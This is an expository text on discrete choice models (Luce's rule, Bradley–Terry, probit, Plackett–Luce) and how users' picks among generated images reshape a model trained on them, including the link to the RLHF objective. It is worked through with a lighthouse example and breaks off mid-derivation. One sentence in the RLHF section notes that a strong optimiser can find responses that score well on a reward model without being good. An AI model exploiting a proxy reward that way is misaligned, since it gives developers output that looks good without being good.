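# Modelling how users pick among generated samples, and the link to RLHF

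## Picking one of several outputs: the setting and the basic ideas

Some image generators return four pictures for each request and let the user enlarge one. If developers later train a new model on a dataset of only the enlarged pictures, the users' choices shape that model, even though nobody asked the users to rate anything. Discrete choice models give the probability that a person picks each option from a short list, so researchers can use them to calculate how these choices affect the new model.

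The best-documented case is Midjourney, a commercial image generator that users at the time reached through a bot on the chat platform Discord. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes the process. A user typed the command /imagine and a prompt (a text description of the picture), the bot returned four images, and the user could then ask for an enlarged, or "upscaled", copy of a favourite. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who enters the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom" and enlarges the top left image. Only enlarged images enter JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney pictures, so the other three are left out.

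Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the *JourneyDB* dataset to test how well vision models understand generated pictures. They crawled Midjourney's public Discord channel and collected 4,692,751 images from 1,730,639 distinct prompts. Every image has a resolution above 1024 × 1024, which fits the claim by Ferbach and colleagues that the dataset contains only upscaled images. There are about 2.7 images per prompt, so people must have run the same prompt more than once or upscaled more than one of the four images.

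A public demonstration of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image model, also offers four images per prompt. On Arena, a website for comparing chat assistants, users see two anonymous responses from different models side by side and vote for one. Sometimes software picks the outputs instead of users. The LAION-Aesthetics datasets, for example, contain generated images that passed a filter trained on human ratings.

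A slate is the set of candidates for one prompt, $K$ is the number of candidates in it, and the pick is the output that the user keeps. Ferbach and colleagues call this process curation. It raises three questions. The first is how likely each candidate in a given slate is to become the pick. The second is what distribution the picks follow over many slates and many users, and how it differs from the distribution of the model's unaided outputs. The third is what a model becomes when developers train it on the picks, perhaps for several generations in a row. The distribution of picks depends on how users choose, and a model trained on picks depends on that distribution, so each answer is needed for the next.

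### Models, rewards and averages

For a fixed prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Running it twice with different random numbers produces two different pictures, and some kinds of picture appear more often than others. The base distribution $p$ gives each output $x$ a probability $p(x)$. (Images vary continuously, so for them $p(x)$ is a density and sums become integrals, but the reasoning is the same.) The standard assumption is that the model draws the $K$ candidates independently, so a red butterfly in the first position doesn't change the probability of one in the second.

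Users' choices determine which outputs are kept but don't change the base distribution $p$. The kept outputs have their own distribution, called the picked distribution. If users chose without looking at the outputs, the two distributions would be equal, so any difference between them comes from users' preferences.

Models of user preference usually give each output $x$ a reward $r(x)$, a number for how much users value it. An analyst can't observe rewards directly and must infer them from users' choices. Only differences in reward can be inferred this way, because adding 5 to the reward of every possible output would not change behaviour. One output can therefore have reward 0 by convention. It often helps to work with the weight $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$, which is always positive and turns differences between rewards into ratios between weights. Under Luce's rule, the most common choice model,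 the probability that a user picks a candidate is proportional to its weight. Using a single function $r$ for all users is a strong assumption, because it treats disagreement between them as noise.

An expectation is an average that counts each output according to its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x).$$

If a model's outputs have reward 0 three quarters of the time and reward 2 the rest of the time, its expected reward is 0.5.

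Comparing two distributions takes another tool, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the average, over draws from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $q$ makes each output than $p$ does. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order matters. Suppose $p$ produces day scenes and night scenes equally often, while $q$ produces only day scenes. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because $p$ produces night scenes and $q$ never does. So with the new distribution in first place, giving up a kind of output has a finite cost, and inventing a kind that the old distribution could not produce has an infinite one. Picking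 obeys the same limit: a user can pass over every night scene but cannot pick one that the model never draws.

Training connects a dataset back to a model. In maximum likelihood training, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives the training examples the highest possible average log-probability. For a coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, the method gives an estimated probability of heads of 0.7. In general, if the data follow a distribution $d$ and the model has distribution $m$, then

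$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}[\ln m(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}[\ln d(x)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, m).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so raising the likelihood means lowering the divergence between data and model. Given enough examples, a model that can represent any distribution will learn to copy $d$. Ferbach and colleagues assume such a model when they derive their central formula. Real networks have limited capacity and finite data, so they copy $d$ only approximately. In the ideal case, one round of training on picks makes the model's distribution equal to the distribution of the picks. The reward shapes this distribution even though it does not appear in the training objective.

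### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of chat assistants bring human preferences into a model more deliberately, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the canonical recipe as the one OpenAI established with InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following language model.

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the web. Developers first train it further on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the sentence. People then compare alternative responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT). A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model, called the policy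 in reinforcement learning, generates responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each whole response, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

If the policy chased the score alone, it would run into trouble. The reward model is a proxy that developers fitted to a limited number of judgements, and a strong enough optimiser will find responses that score well without being good. It may also damage abilities that the model had before. The objective therefore contains a penalty for moving away from the starting point. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, developers look for

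$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much divergence from the reference model counts against reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The policy that maximises the whole expression is the RLHF optimum. Lambert reports that practitioners think of the divergence as a budget and ask how best to use it.

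RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLHF remains the main tool where no such check exists and the only standard is what people like.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that with very large slates and Luce's rule, the picked distribution is an RLHF optimum, a connection they call surprising. Training on picked images is simpler than the RLHF pipeline. It uses no reward model, its objective has no penalty term, and its training data contain no examples of what users disliked.

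### Where the ideas come from

The choice models are much older than the generators. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the rule for choosing between two options to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce used an axiom about choice to derive a rule for any number of options, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two. Economists took up this work in the 1960s, and McFadden (1976) surveyed their results in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area, Daniel McFadden had used the theory and household surveys to forecast that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, against an official forecast of about 15 per cent. The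 figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent, but he later wrote in Access Magazine that his forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. RLHF in its modern form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short stretches of play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues made the link between the two traditions explicit for models trained on users' picks. Later work has loosened that paper's assumptions about users. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets preferences vary between users, and Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences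 shift as people see more of a model's output.

### A model with three kinds of output

The formulas are easiest to follow on an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose every picture the model produces for the prompt "a lighthouse" is one of three types. Type A is a plain daytime view, type B shows the lighthouse at dusk, and type C shows it in a storm. Users care only about the type, so two pictures of the same type have the same reward.

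| Type | Base probability $p$ | Reward $r$ | Weight $w = e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 |

The reward of A is 0 by convention, and each step down the table doubles the weight. The model draws the candidates independently, so a slate of four may well contain the same type several times, for instance three daytime views and one at dusk. Users like storms best, but the model produces them least often, so many slates will contain no storm and the user will have to pick another type.

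## From reward to the probability of being picked

Suppose the model answers the lighthouse prompt with one daytime view, two views at dusk and one storm. Their weights are 1, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 9. Luce's rule divides each candidate's weight by this sum:

$$P(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_K) = \frac{w(x_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w(x_j)} = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

The user keeps the daytime view with probability 1/9, each of the dusk views with probability 2/9 and the storm with probability 4/9, so even the most likely choice is picked less than half the time. Ferbach and colleagues use this formula to model the user and call it a generalised Bradley–Terry model. In machine learning it is called softmax.

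Many other formulas would also favour high rewards, so this one needs a justification. It has two standard derivations. Luce's starts from a rule about odds, without describing how users decide. The other starts from a user who looks for the best candidate but judges each one with random error.

### Constant odds

The odds between two candidates are the probability of picking one divided by the probability of picking the other. Luce's choice axiom states that these odds are the same in every slate that contains both. If users who see only a storm and a daytime view pick the storm four times as often, they must still pick it four times as often as the daytime view when two dusk views are added to the slate. The dusk views take picks from the other two in proportion to their original shares. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Probabilistic Choice Models*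 (Heckman, 2023) adds a second axiom, positivity, under which every candidate has some chance of being picked.

These two axioms are enough to produce the weights. Take any output $z$ as a benchmark and define the weight of $x$ as its odds against $z$ when the user sees only those two:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \{x,z\})}{P(z \mid \{x,z\})}.$$

In a larger slate $S$ that contains $z$, the axiom says the odds are unchanged, so $P(x \mid S) = w(x)\,P(z \mid S)$. The probabilities in the slate sum to one, which gives $1 = P(z \mid S)\sum_{y \in S} w(y)$. Solving for $P(z \mid S)$ and substituting it back yields

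$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)}.$$

If the slate does not contain $z$, imagine adding it. The odds among the original candidates stay as they were, so they are still ratios of weights, and the same formula follows. Rewards come in only at the end, as the logarithms of the weights. A different benchmark would multiply every weight by the same number, which cancels. (Heckman makes the irrelevance of the benchmark an extra assumption, but it already follows if the axiom holds for slates of three.)

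Without the axiom, a researcher would need five numbers to describe how users choose among three types of picture: one for each of the three pairs and two for the slate with all three. Luce's rule reduces these to two, the odds of dusk against day and of storm against day. The rule then predicts that users will prefer storm to dusk by 2 to 1, which an experiment could test.

This saving matters more for generated pictures, because nearly every slate is new and no record of past choices could cover it. Heckman notes that economists who express reward as a function of a product's characteristics can use the rule to forecast demand for a product that does not exist yet. A reward model similarly lets developers forecast choices among pictures that nobody has seen. These forecasts are reliable only if the axiom holds, though, and near-duplicate candidates are well known to violate it.

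### Adding noise to the rewards

In a random utility model the user gives each candidate a total

$$u_k = r(x_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

and picks the highest. The reward $r(x_k)$ is fixed, while $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, give two possible reasons for the noise. A person may lack information about the options, as when someone glances at four thumbnails without studying them. Or preferences may vary across the population in ways that the reward leaves out.

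Every noise distribution gives a choice model. Luce's rule results if the noise is independent from one candidate to the next and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, for which

$$P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t}).$$

The standard Gumbel distribution has density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Statisticians use it to describe the largest of many measurements. *Discrete Choice & Applications* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2024) introduces it as a convenient choice of noise, and the calculation shows why it is convenient.

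Write $r_k$ for $r(x_k)$ and suppose that the noise on candidate 1 happens to equal $t$. Candidate 1 then wins if every other candidate has noise below $t + r_1 - r_k$. Because the noises are independent, the probability of this is a product, and the product of exponentials turns into a sum in the exponent:

$$\prod_{k \ne 1} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(t + r_1 - r_k)}\right) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{k \ne 1} e^{r_k - r_1}\Big).$$

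To allow for every possible value of $t$, multiply by the density and integrate. The density contributes one more term to the sum, equal to $e^{r_1 - r_1} = 1$, so that

$$P(x_1) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp(-c\,e^{-t})\,dt, \qquad c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r_k - r_1}.$$

Substituting $s = e^{-t}$ reduces the integral to $\int_0^\infty e^{-cs}\,ds = 1/c$. This equals $e^{r_1} / \sum_k e^{r_k}$, which is the probability given by Luce's rule.

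Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* proves this rule, which economists call "logit", more briefly. When several totals each include Gumbel noise, the highest also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logarithm of the summed weights. A candidate's rivals can therefore be treated as a single rival whose weight is the sum of theirs. In the lighthouse slate, the storm has weight 4 and its rivals have weights 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5, so the storm wins with probability 4/(4 + 5).

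The converse also holds. According to Heckman, Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that Luce's axioms, together with a technical condition on the noise, imply the Gumbel distribution. So in random utility models with independent noise, an analyst who assumes constant odds for slates of every size in effect assumes Gumbel noise.

### Pairs and rankings

With two candidates, Luce's rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

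$$P(x_1 \text{ over } x_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference in reward between the two samples. If the difference is zero, each has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. The chance of picking the sample with the higher reward is 67 per cent for the step from day to dusk (0.69) and 80 per cent for the step from day to storm (1.39). The curve flattens beyond that, reaching 95 per cent at a difference of 3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents this formula as the standard basis for learning a reward model in RLHF, where the data usually consist of pairs.

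Sometimes people rank the whole slate. A ranking model follows if they pick a favourite by Luce's rule, set it aside, pick again from the rest, and continue until nothing remains. This is the Plackett–Luce model, and its probabilities are products of ordinary pick probabilities. For the lighthouse slate, the probability of the order storm, first dusk view, second dusk view, daytime view is

$$\frac{4}{9} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} \times 1 = \frac{16}{135} \approx 0.119.$$

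The exact reverse has probability $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{2}{8} \times \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{108}$, or about 0.009. Adding Gumbel noise to each reward once and sorting the totals gives the same distribution of rankings as redrawing the noise for each pick. The model also covers partial rankings. A user who enlarges the storm and then one of the dusk views has revealed their top two choices, provided they enlarged the image they liked better first.

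### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise might seem more natural than Gumbel noise, since errors with many small causes tend to be Gaussian. A random utility model with normally distributed noise is called a probit model. For two candidates with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of picking the first is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

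The probit and Bradley–Terry models predict similar choices when rewards differ by ordinary amounts. If probit's Gaussian noise has the same variance as Bradley–Terry's Gumbel noise, $\pi^2/6$, users prefer the storm to the daytime view 78 per cent of the time under probit and 80 per cent under Bradley–Terry. A few hundred picks would not be enough to show which model is right. The predictions differ much more for rare events. When one candidate has a reward 8 higher, the other has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being picked under Bradley–Terry and about 1 in 190,000 under probit. This difference in the tails also makes the models diverge in very large slates, where some candidate nearly always has extreme noise.

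Probit has a simple formula only when there are two candidates. Heckman shows that three candidates require a double integral over a bivariate normal density, and he warns that larger sets become impractical. However, probit can represent noise that is correlated between candidates. Koyejo's Stanford course lectures, *Human Preference Models*, describe a joint distribution over the noise as the remedy for a logistic model that cannot capture such correlations.

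Under both models, and under any random utility model in which the slate doesn't alter the user's evaluations, adding a candidate cannot make the user more likely to pick one that was already there. Chierichetti and colleagues call this regularity. Regularity is weaker than Luce's axiom, so users may violate the axiom and still behave as though they were maximising a noisy utility.

### What picks cannot reveal

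Under Luce's rule, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probability of each pick, so picks reveal only the differences between rewards. Someone who finds all four lighthouses superb and someone who finds them all poor will choose among them with the same probabilities if the reward differences between the pictures are the same for both. Zeng and colleagues point out that in reward learning, many reward functions fit the data equally well, but fixing the reward of one reference option can make the reward function unique.

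Each prompt needs its own constant because users only compare pictures made from the same prompt. Their picks among lighthouses don't show whether they like the model's lighthouses better than its butterflies. An interface could recover part of this information by recording when users reject the whole slate. "None of these" would then count as an option with reward zero, and the data would show which prompts produce pictures that mostly lose to it.

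Picks also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. Suppose the noise is $\eta$ times as large, so that $u_k = r_k + \eta\varepsilon_k$. Dividing every $u_k$ by $\eta$ does not change which is highest, so the user behaves like someone with rewards $r_k/\eta$ and standard noise. For example, rewards of 0, 0.69 and 1.39 with standard noise produce the same picks as rewards of 0, 6.9 and 13.9 with noise ten times as large. Researchers therefore fix the size of the noise and measure rewards relative to it.

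The convention is harmless within one dataset but can mislead when comparing rewards fitted to different datasets. If a company enlarges its thumbnails and the odds of users picking a storm over a daytime view rise from 4:1 to 16:1, the fitted difference in reward doubles. The larger pictures may have made storms more appealing, or users may have made fewer mistakes, and the picks fit both explanations equally well.

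To study the effect of more careful choosing, it helps to hold the rewards fixed and vary a separate number, the sharpness $\tau = 1/\eta$. Candidates then have weights $e^{\tau r}$, and

$$P_\tau(x_k) = \frac{e^{\tau r_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau r_j}}.$$

For the lighthouse slate the probabilities are as follows.

| Sharpness $\tau$ | Daytime view | Each dusk view | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
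| 1 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.940 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $\tau = 0$ the user picks at random. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the rule approaches best-of-$K$, where the user always keeps the candidate with the highest reward. Luce's original rule is the case $\tau = 1$. Picks depend only on the product $\tau r$, so estimating $\tau$ requires outside information about the rewards.

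### Picking as noisily rational choice

Researchers who teach robots from human behaviour use the same formula under another name. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. For example, when a person switches a robot off, the options are "off" and "do nothing", and choosing "off" is evidence that the robot's plan had a low reward. The analyst often has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. A pick from a slate is one of the easier cases because the options are on the screen, but the analyst still needs a record of those the user passed over.

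Jeon and colleagues derive the formula without assuming any noise distribution. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough, and suppose that the user's average reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount $\epsilon$. Of the many sets of probabilities that meet this condition, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, on the grounds that it adds no further assumption about the person. Entropy, $-\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

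The solution takes one line of calculus. With $\tau$ as the multiplier for the condition on average reward and $\lambda$ as the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to $P_k$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P_k - 1 + \tau r_k + \lambda = 0,$$

so $P_k$ is proportional to $e^{\tau r_k}$. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of $\tau$. In the lighthouse slate the best reward is 1.39, and random picking falls short of it by 0.69 on average. The shortfall is 0.46 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.28 at $\tau = 2$. A user who did worse than random would have a negative $\tau$. Jeon and colleagues call the extreme case, a person who always picks the worst option, anti-rational.

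Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and this choice rule are equivalent is too strong as a claim about how people behave. A user might look through the slate from left to right and keep the first picture at least as good as a dusk view. If the order is day, dusk, dusk, storm, this person always keeps the first dusk view. The average reward is 0.69, the same as for someone who picks at random, so the derivation would give $\tau = 0$ and equal probabilities for all four pictures. The maximum-entropy argument gives a sensible default when the analyst knows only how well users do on average, but it is not evidence that real users follow the formula.

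Feng and colleagues describe a closely related version, in which the probabilities maximise expected reward plus $1/\tau$ times their entropy. This objective closely resembles the one in RLHF, except that it has a bonus for spreading choices over the slate instead of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### What a slate is worth to the user

Gumbel noise also gives a simple formula for the average utility that a user gets from a slate. The highest total is below $t$ only if all of them are, so

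$$P\big(\max_k u_k \le t\big) = \prod_k \exp\!\left(-e^{-(t - r_k)}\right) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_k w(x_k)\Big).$$

This is a Gumbel distribution shifted to the right by the logarithm of the summed weights. The mean of the standard Gumbel distribution is Euler's constant $\gamma \approx 0.577$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k u_k\big] = \ln \sum_{k} w(x_k) + \gamma.$$

The lighthouse slate has an expected utility of $\ln 9 + 0.577$, or about 2.77. For a general sharpness $\tau$, with the rewards held fixed, the expected utility is $\frac{1}{\tau}\big(\ln \sum_k e^{\tau r_k} + \gamma\big)$, which approaches the highest reward in the slate as $\tau$ grows.

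Transport economists use the same quantity to value changes to a network. Notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, derive the change in consumer surplus under the logit model from the difference between the log-sums before and after. If a candidate's reward rises slightly, the expected utility of the slate rises by that amount times the probability of picking the candidate. Feng and colleagues make this relation the basis of a general theory. In the lighthouse slate, raising the storm's reward by 0.09 raises expected utility by about 0.04, because users pick the storm four times in nine.

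According to this formula, showing another candidate always helps, but by less and less. If all the candidates have equal reward, going from one to four adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to expected utility, and going from four to eight adds only 0.69, as does each further doubling. The formula leaves out the time people spend looking. A developer who subtracted even a small penalty for this time with each extra picture would stop at some finite number.

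The gain also depends on what the noise represents. Four plain daytime views have the same expected utility as a single storm, even though each view has reward zero. If the noise represents real differences in taste, such as a liking for one particular sky, a wider choice helps people find a picture that suits them. But if it represents hasty judgement, the four views are worth no more than one. McFadden distinguishes these two kinds of utility in work on consumer welfare: the utility that drives a decision and the utility a person experiences afterwards.

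An extra candidate can help under one reading and hurt under the other. Adding a second daytime view to the lighthouse slate raises the summed weight from 9 to 10, which raises expected utility by 0.11. But the new picture takes some picks away from the storm and dusk views, so the average reward of the kept picture falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

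## The distribution of the picked output

The lighthouse slate with one daytime view, two dusk views and a storm is one of many the model could produce. It could instead produce four daytime views, and then the user would keep a daytime view whatever their taste. The mix of pictures in a dataset of picks is therefore an average over slates as well as over choices.

### Averaging over slates

Take a particular output $x$ and suppose first that it becomes the pick from position 1. The model draws $x$ there with probability $p(x)$ and fills the other $K-1$ positions with fresh draws $X_2, \dots, X_K$. Luce's rule then gives the chance that the user keeps position 1. Averaged over the rivals, the probability of both events is

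$$p(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + \sum_{j=2}^{K} w(X_j)}\right].$$

Every other position has the same probability, because the draws are independent and the rule ignores the order of the candidates. The user keeps only one position, so the $K$ probabilities add up. The picked distribution is

$$p_K(x) = p(x)\, H_K(x), \qquad H_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\, w(x)}{w(x) + \sum_{j=2}^{K} w(X_j)}\right].$$

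Ferbach and colleagues derive this formula for the reweighting factor $H_K$ by the same symmetry argument. For a storm in a slate of two, the single rival is a daytime view, a dusk view or another storm, so

$$H_2(\text{storm}) = 2\left(0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{5} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{4}{8}\right) = 1.46,$$

and storms go from 10 per cent of outputs to 14.6 per cent of picks. With four candidates there are ten possible combinations of three rivals, and the same arithmetic gives a factor of 1.87.

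| | Base | Luce, $K=2$ | Luce, $K=4$ | Luce, $K\to\infty$ | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime (A) | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.442 | 0.375 | 0.130 |
| Dusk (B) | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.371 | 0.375 | 0.527 |
| Storm (C) | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.344 |
| Mean reward | 0.347 | 0.445 | 0.516 | 0.607 | 0.842 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.522 |

Daytime views are still the most common pick when users choose from slates of four. A slate contains no storm with probability $0.9^4$, or 66 per cent, so storms can make up at most 34 per cent of picks, however users choose. Under Luce's rule they make up 19 per cent, so users pick a storm from a little over half of the slates that contain one.

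### How far picking can move the distribution

The picked probabilities sum to one, so $H_K$ averages to one under the base distribution. If picking makes some outputs more likely, it must make others less likely.

The factor rises with reward. For any fixed set of rivals with total weight $c$, the fraction $w/(w+c)$ increases with $w$, and it still does after averaging over rivals. Picking therefore never lowers the mean reward. Outputs with equal reward have the same factor, so picking doesn't change their relative frequency. If the model draws stormy lighthouses with red roofs twice as often as equally good ones with white roofs, the ratio among the picks is still two to one.

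For $K \ge 2$, the fraction inside the average is always below one, so $H_K(x) < K$. A slate of four therefore can't make any picture more than four times as common as it was in the base distribution. The KL divergence of the picks from the base distribution is the average of $\ln H_K$ over the picks, so it is below $\ln K$. At $K = 4$ this bound is 1.39 nats, while the actual divergence for the lighthouses is 0.061 nats.

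*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves a much tighter bound. For any slate size, the divergence of the picks from the base is at most what a Luce chooser would produce with unlimited candidates, provided that this limit is finite. For the lighthouses, the limit is 0.137 nats. Larger slates can bring the divergence close to this limit, whereas $\ln K$ keeps growing.

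An earlier bound, which Phan and colleagues attribute to Aminian and co-authors, uses only the range of the rewards. For lighthouses in slates of four, it gives 0.83 nats, and it approaches 1.39 as slates grow. Its weakness is that it does not account for how common the good outputs are. Phan and colleagues tested this on a model with eight possible outputs. They kept the rewards between 0 and 1 but moved the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones. The divergence rose substantially as the high-reward outputs became rarer, while the older bound stayed the same.

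Phan and colleagues also show how to estimate an upper bound from the slates, without knowing $p$. For each slate, the analyst computes the Luce probabilities of the candidates and subtracts their entropy from $\ln K$. The slate with one daytime view, two dusk views and a storm gives 0.113. The average over all lighthouse slates of four is 0.085, against a true divergence of 0.061. They prove that this average never exceeds the unlimited-slate divergence by more than $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, and a numerical search for bad cases suggests that the worst excess is nearer 0.15. The analyst still needs the rewards, on the right scale, to compute the probabilities.

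### Slates of two

With two candidates, the fraction inside $H_2$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that $x$ beats its rival. Hence

$$p_2(x) = 2\,p(x)\,\Pr(x \text{ beats a fresh draw}).$$

A storm beats a fresh draw 73 per cent of the time, and doubling 0.73 gives the factor of 1.46 found above. An output that wins half its comparisons is as common among the picked outputs as among the generated ones.

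This version of the formula doesn't require Luce's rule. The derivation used only the symmetry between positions and the fact that the user keeps one candidate, so it holds for any table of pairwise probabilities, including probit's and those that no reward function could produce. For example, suppose users always prefer dusk to day, storm to dusk and day to storm, and the model draws the three types equally often. Each type then wins half its comparisons, so the picks have the same distribution as the base, just as they would if users picked at random.

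If users favour the left-hand picture, the win probability in the formula becomes an average over the two positions. For larger slates, the factor under any rule is $K$ times the probability that $x$ wins against $K-1$ fresh draws. Pairwise data alone cannot determine that probability, so calculating it requires a model such as Luce's.

### Very large slates

To see what happens as $K$ grows, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $K$:

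$$H_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{\frac{1}{K}w(x) + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\overline{W}}\right],$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the average weight of the $K-1$ rivals. The first term in the denominator vanishes. By the law of large numbers, $\overline{W}$ settles down to the mean weight under the base distribution, so that

$$p_K(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[w(y)]}.$$

This result is Lemma 2.1 in Ferbach and colleagues' paper. The limit is an exponential tilt of the base distribution, the same form as an RLHF optimum. The lighthouses have mean weight $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6$, and dividing each weight by this mean gives limiting factors of 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5. The factors converge because the average weight of the candidates barely varies from one very large slate to the next.

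Ferbach and colleagues take the limit inside the average without much comment, although the ratio there can be as large as $K$. The step is valid because a fresh draw's weight exceeds some positive level with positive probability, and the chance that fewer than half the expected number of rivals exceed that level falls exponentially with $K$. Slates where this happens contribute at most $K$ times that chance, so their contribution tends to zero. On all other slates, the ratio stays below a bound that doesn't depend on $K$.

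The lemma requires the mean weight to be finite. If high rewards are so common that the mean weight is infinite, then as slates grow, $H_K(x)$ tends to zero for every output and the picks shift towards ever higher rewards. This cannot happen when rewards are bounded.

Economists have used a similar formula for choice among a continuum of products. *Continuous Assortment Optimization with Logit Choice Probabilities under Incomplete Information* (2018) obtains it as the limit of the ordinary logit model as the number of products goes to infinity. The paper leaves open whether a random utility model exists for the continuum itself, since a shopper would have to find the maximum of uncountably many noisy values. Slates avoid that difficulty because every slate is finite, and the limit is taken only of the picked output's distribution.

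### Luce's rule as a sampling algorithm

Statisticians used this calculation in sampling-importance-resampling long before image generators existed. They use the method when they know a target distribution only up to a constant and can't sample from it directly. They draw $K$ candidates from another distribution, weight each by the ratio of its target probability to its probability of being drawn, and keep one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The method is exact only in the limit as $K$ goes to infinity.

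If the target is the exponential tilt above, the ratio for a candidate is its weight $w(x)$ divided by the mean weight. The mean weight is the same for every candidate, so it cancels and leaves Luce's rule. A user who follows this rule therefore carries out the last two steps of the algorithm without knowing any of the model's probabilities.

Software can do the same with a reward model in place of the user, as Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose for language models in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. The program draws $n$ responses, scores them and applies Luce's rule with sharpness $\tau$, which they write as one over a temperature. Ordinary best-of-$n$ can be adjusted only through $n$, and soft best-of-$n$ adds the sharpness. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, values this added control for robots, which must act on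 time, because adjusting the sharpness, unlike changing $n$, does not alter the amount of computation.

How many candidates does the approximation need? The function $1/(w+s)$ is convex in $s$, so replacing the rivals' total weight by its mean can only lower the average. This gives

$$H_K(x) \ge \frac{w(x)}{\frac{1}{K}w(x) + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_p[w]}.$$

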